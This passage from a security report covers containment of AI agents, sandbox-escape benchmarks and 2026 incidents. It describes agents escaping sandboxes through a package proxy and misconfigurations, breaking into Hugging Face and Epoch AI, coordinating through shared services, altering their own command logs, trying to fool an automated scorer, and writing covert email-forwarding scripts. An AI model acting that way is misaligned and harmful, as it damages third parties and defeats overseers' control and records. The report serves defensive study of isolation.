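The failures occur because a mediator below the file system receives disk writes without the operations that caused them. When a user creates a folder, for example, the file system changes a block that lists the folder's contents and another that marks which parts of the disk are in use. Deleting a different folder might change the same two blocks. If both happen at once, the mediator receives four unlabelled writes and cannot determine which pair belongs to which operation, or whether the user had permission for either. To do so, it would have to reconstruct most of the file system's work, and would become as complicated as the code it was supposed to check.

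Engineers can meet the other three conditions through the design of the system around the generated code. Completeness requires every change to pass through the mediator. A driver that could write to memory the kernel also uses could cause harm without proposing a change, so the mediator must control shared memory and set the IOMMU's tables. Enumerable outcomes requires the specification to list every result the device can report, because the mediator has no rule for a result outside the list. Explicit durability requires a separate command to save data permanently, because a disk may report success while the data is still in temporary storage that a power cut would erase. The mediator must be able to check that command.

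Hu and colleagues recommend placing the mediator at the level where people state the request. A mediator could supervise a generated file system if it received requests such as "create this folder for this user". It would then have to keep its own record of each file's name and a fingerprint of its contents, which is much more than a list of free queue slots.

Most generated code is further from meeting the conditions. A disk write has an exact specification because engineers agreed on what disks do. When a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, nobody has specified which files it should move. A mediator could still restrict the agent to a list of permitted folders, as Airlock does, but the user's request would be too imprecise to check each action against.

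Hu and colleagues guarantee only that, if the specification and the mediator are correct, every sequence of actions the mediator carries out is the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. A driver that proposes nothing satisfies this, so the guarantee doesn't cover availability. It also doesn't cover information leaked through timing. The mediator would enforce any mistake in the specification. If the disk specification had not fixed the first block, for example, the mediator would have carried out the write to block 200.

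The trusted base also includes code below the mediator that turns each approved command into the signals a particular device expects. Hu and colleagues leave open whether to prove that code correct or only audit it, and they do not claim that their trusted base is smaller than the one a proof would need. Their claimed advantage is that the mediator stays the same when a model rewrites the driver, so nobody has to prove the new version correct.

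### What the boundaries cost

Isolation barely slows a program that spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the added delay was at most 1% of that time. Sequential file reads were 20% to 40% slower, but the agents did few of them while anyone was waiting. The slowdown would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project.

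The same caution applies to the other measurements:

| Design | Where the researchers measured it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| KNOX | Intel processor and NVIDIA accelerator | Under 1% of running time, on top of the confidential virtual machine |
| Airlock | Low-cost board that imitates the required hardware | Under 15% for files and for delay on short messages, but 51% to 70% less data per second over the virtual connection |
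| Guillotine | Not built | Unknown |
| Hu and colleagues' mediator | Not built | Unknown |

KNOX's checks took between 18 and 53 milliseconds per task, while the tasks themselves took from 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. The percentage overhead is small mainly because the models are slow. Duddu and colleagues leave out the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself, which earlier benchmarks put below 7% for running models. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential VMs Explained* that these machines also affect start-up time, memory management, and input and output. Slower start-up would matter to an operator who creates a new machine for every snippet of code.

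Airlock's figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the Arm features it needs was available. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the loss of bandwidth to have little effect on typical agent tasks. That seems likely for requests to a model, but less likely for downloads of large datasets. They recovered some speed by letting the two virtual machines signal each other without involving the host, which cut the typical round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

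A disk driver involves no slow model whose running time would mask the mediator's delay. In Hu and colleagues' design, the mediator checks a proposal, issues the command and records the result under a single lock, so it handles one command at a time. If those steps took 20 microseconds together, the mediator could complete at most 50,000 commands a second. Fast solid-state drives can handle far more by working on many commands at once, and people would want a custom driver largely to use that speed. The driver may also have to plan again whenever the queue changes before its proposal arrives. It is an open question whether enough of the speed gain from a custom driver would remain, and Hu and colleagues call doubts about this fair.

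Hostile code can also do harm by not doing its job, and Airlock's guarantees don't cover this either. An agent that stops is usually only a nuisance, but a disk driver that stops can bring down the machine. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, limits on repeated requests, or a fallback. The fallback could be an older, slower driver behind the same mediator, which would limit the damage if that driver were also faulty.

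## Containment tests and the incidents of 2026

Only a test can show whether an AI agent can get through the isolation boundaries people already use, because a design describes only what a boundary should do. Researchers have run such tests on containers. In 2026, agents also escaped from several test environments that their operators believed were closed.

### Escapes from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In each of 18 scenarios, a model works at a command line inside a container and has to read a file outside the container. The container and the file are both inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

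The researchers planted a weakness in every scenario. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in a container's settings or the software that runs it, and six are at the level of the host's kernel. They tell the model that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it.

A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5. A professional who knew the field would need under ten minutes at level 1 and one to two hours at level 5. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for five of the models, which had about five attempts at each scenario:

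| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The first three models come from the original tests, which the team published in March 2026. The researchers added the other two soon afterwards and let them process up to 40 times as much text in each attempt. Success tends to rise with that limit, so better models may not account for the whole improvement. The paper's discussion reports no successes for Claude Opus 4.5 at level 5, but its full table shows two, both in one kernel scenario.

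Most of the easiest scenarios involve configuration mistakes, such as giving a container full privileges or letting it write to the host's settings. Marchand and colleagues note that these mistakes occur in developers' tools and quickly built prototypes. An operator who makes such a mistake should assume that a capable model can escape the container.

Kernel flaws were harder to exploit, but some models succeeded. GPT-5 succeeded in 10 of its 30 attempts at the six kernel scenarios, including all five attempts at one based on a serious Linux flaw from 2022. The paper's table contradicts Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, which reported that the models solved no kernel-level exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts.

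Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it crashed its own sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in real use, a crash would stop the agent and attract attention.

The successful escapes used no new flaws. This is weak evidence about whether models can find them, because the researchers gave every scenario a known solution that didn't require one. During development, models found four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login details left in the virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the planted one. An operator therefore has to close every route out of a container, including those nobody thought to test.

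GPT-5.2's low score of 27% reflects its willingness to continue as well as its ability. In 92% of its failures, it stopped trying before it reached its limit, which Opus 4.5 never did. It also often refused to continue partway through. The score is therefore a poor guide to how a version trained or persuaded to persist would perform.

None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will escape in ordinary use. That chance is roughly

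P(escape) = P(weakness present) × P(agent tries) × P(success if it tries).

SandboxEscapeBench measures only the last term, the chance that an escape attempt succeeds when the container has a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that one container in 20 has an easy weakness, and that an agent tries to escape in one task in 10,000 and always succeeds when the weakness is there. It would escape in one task in 200,000. A hostile agent that tried every time would escape in one task in 20. The benchmark score would be 100% in both cases.

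Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on ordinary containers alone, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. The choice of virtual machine also matters. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that a model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from the smaller Firecracker, though it might have done so with more time. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents asked to communicate across isolated machines could do so through shared hardware. Guillotine's separate cores and memory would reduce this kind of side channel.

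### Which boundary failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own container without a direct internet connection. Agents could install software through a package proxy, an internal server that fetched packages from outside. The proxy ran JFrog's Artifactory.

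Agents reached the internet through the proxy. They then used login details they found online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break into that company. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date in July | Boundary that failed | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Package proxy | Access to the public internet |
| 9 | Boundary between a sandbox and the virtual machine around it | Full control inside that virtual machine |
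| 11–13 | Hugging Face's defences | Code running on 41 of its production workers |
| 19 | Kernel of a machine that ran the proxy | Control of that machine, then of the connected cluster |

The events of 9 July help to distinguish the sandbox boundary from the network boundary. An agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through an insecure proxy that OpenAI had exempted from its general ban on internet access.

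Stricter memory checks on the sandbox's processor would not have blocked that route, because the agent was sending requests over a connection it was allowed to use and the flaw was in the proxy, a separate service. Memory checks on the proxy's processor would have helped only if the flaw was a memory error. In June, agents exploited an earlier flaw in the same product, a mistake in how it validated credentials. Neither memory tagging nor CHERI would stop that kind of mistake.

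The processor checks are more relevant to the failures of 9 and 19 July, because host isolation also broke down. Whether the checks would have helped depends on the flaws involved. The kernel flaw involved in the 19 July failure was already public, so updating promptly might have been enough.

The proxy did much the same job as Hu and colleagues' mediator, but Artifactory is a general-purpose product with user accounts, plugins and administrator functions, none of which an agent needs for installing packages. An operator could instead copy approved packages into the sandbox before a test and provide no proxy. That would remove the route, but agents could then install only what the operator had anticipated.

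OpenAI had earlier warnings about the proxy. In May, agents used it to leave notes for one another and, by the end of the month, to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the proxy failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were using a different flaw. Fixing one flaw did little to protect the proxy because capable agents kept finding others.

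### Isolation between agents

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that boundary failed without any flaw in a processor or hypervisor. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the proxy. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

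The agents needed only the permissions they already had for installing packages, because the proxy was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Separate virtual machines with perfect memory protection would have left this channel open. To keep agents isolated, an operator has to give each one its own copy of every service, or make sure no agent can see what another does in a shared service.

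Wijk and colleagues also found that agents altered the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. A record is therefore more trustworthy if a component outside the agent's reach writes it, as Airlock's supervisor does.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, their code was hostile, because OpenAI had not authorised the attack.

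The incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that restoring those instructions and the product's surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests.

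OpenAI ran those experiments itself, on a problem it already knew about. The reduction is also little reassurance to a company testing an unfinished model, or to the victim of an attacker who has removed the safeguards. In both cases, the boundary around the model has to work without those safeguards.

The independent investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They did not examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure or try to confirm OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the kernel failure on 19 July.

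### Routes that were already open

Some agents reached outside systems without defeating any isolation. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) distinguishes the exploitation in the Hugging Face case from misconfigured tests at Anthropic. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, describes three Anthropic incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In some of the year's cases, operators told the models that they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open.

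A stronger hypervisor would not have closed such a route, because the operator's settings permitted the traffic. A simple test would be more useful. Before starting the agent, the operator could run an ordinary program in the same sandbox and check whether it can reach an outside address. This would find an open connection, but not a flaw in a permitted service.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This rate applies only to the models and tasks in the study, and the companies' disclosures don't include the total number of runs needed to calculate a similar one.

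Hostile code can also leave a sandbox when a program outside runs it. The security company Pillar Security found that trusted tools outside a sandbox executed what agents had written inside it. Miner calls this a host-trust handoff and lists the coding tool Cursor among the cases. Even if the processor and kernel enforce the sandbox perfectly, the host still runs the agent's code with the user's permissions.

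To address this danger, NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent's writes to configuration files. The same caution should apply to any file that leaves the sandbox. An admission check at that point would treat the file as untrusted code, even if it arrived in the user's usual working folder.

Sometimes a person provides that check. In a case from the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted. This is encouraging, but a maintainer who accepted a well-hidden change might never discover it, and the case would go unreported.

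### How many developers use a sandbox

These boundaries protect only the people who use them. In Prasakis's survey, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of that last group, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort.

Even if the 68 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would put the true share of current sandbox users between about 28% and 50%. A third of the respondents worked in security, so developers in general probably use sandboxes less often, though the survey cannot establish that.

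Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. An operator who fixes these problems usually has to make openings in the sandbox, which makes it harder to secure. OpenAI's proxy existed so that agents could install software, and Pillar Security's cases depended on files that tools outside the sandbox could use. A sandbox with no openings would be safer, but many developers would switch it off.

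Some people who use a sandbox may have only a container. Marchand and colleagues report that much open-source agent software and many tools for developers' own machines rely on Docker, a common container system. Large companies that serve models more often use microVMs or gVisor. Cloud services therefore tend to have the strongest isolation in common use, while many coding agents run on personal machines with weaker isolation or none.

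### Changes and later cases

After the July incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment, removed the package proxy and at first blocked all outbound traffic. In the longer term, it plans to run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so that one faulty service should no longer be enough for an escape.

OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

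Another agent escaped on 20 September, after some of this work. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the monitoring worked but could not stop the agent automatically.

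In October, an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs repeated part of the July pattern. The Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru) describes about 40 agents assigned to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Trajectory Labs had deliberately made the task impossible and repeatedly told the agents never to stop. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the mathematics benchmark, and looked for administrators' login details.

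Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment tested what agents do under pressure, using extreme instructions that few users would give. The result also suggests that replacing a website with a copy does not contain agents that can still reach the original.

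Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but did not run them or send any email. OpenAI, which disclosed the case on 18 November, suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, but was uncertain. An admission check could have examined the scripts before any attempt to run them, whereas a run-time check would have had nothing to detect.

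The known cases are a selected sample. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. If so, at most about a third were public. Many of the 80 may have been minor, and the complaint does not claim that all of them were successful attacks.

Both counts would miss incidents that nobody noticed. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. A less watchful victim might have reported nothing. Neither count comes with the total number of agent runs, so 80 incidents could be a high rate or a very low one.
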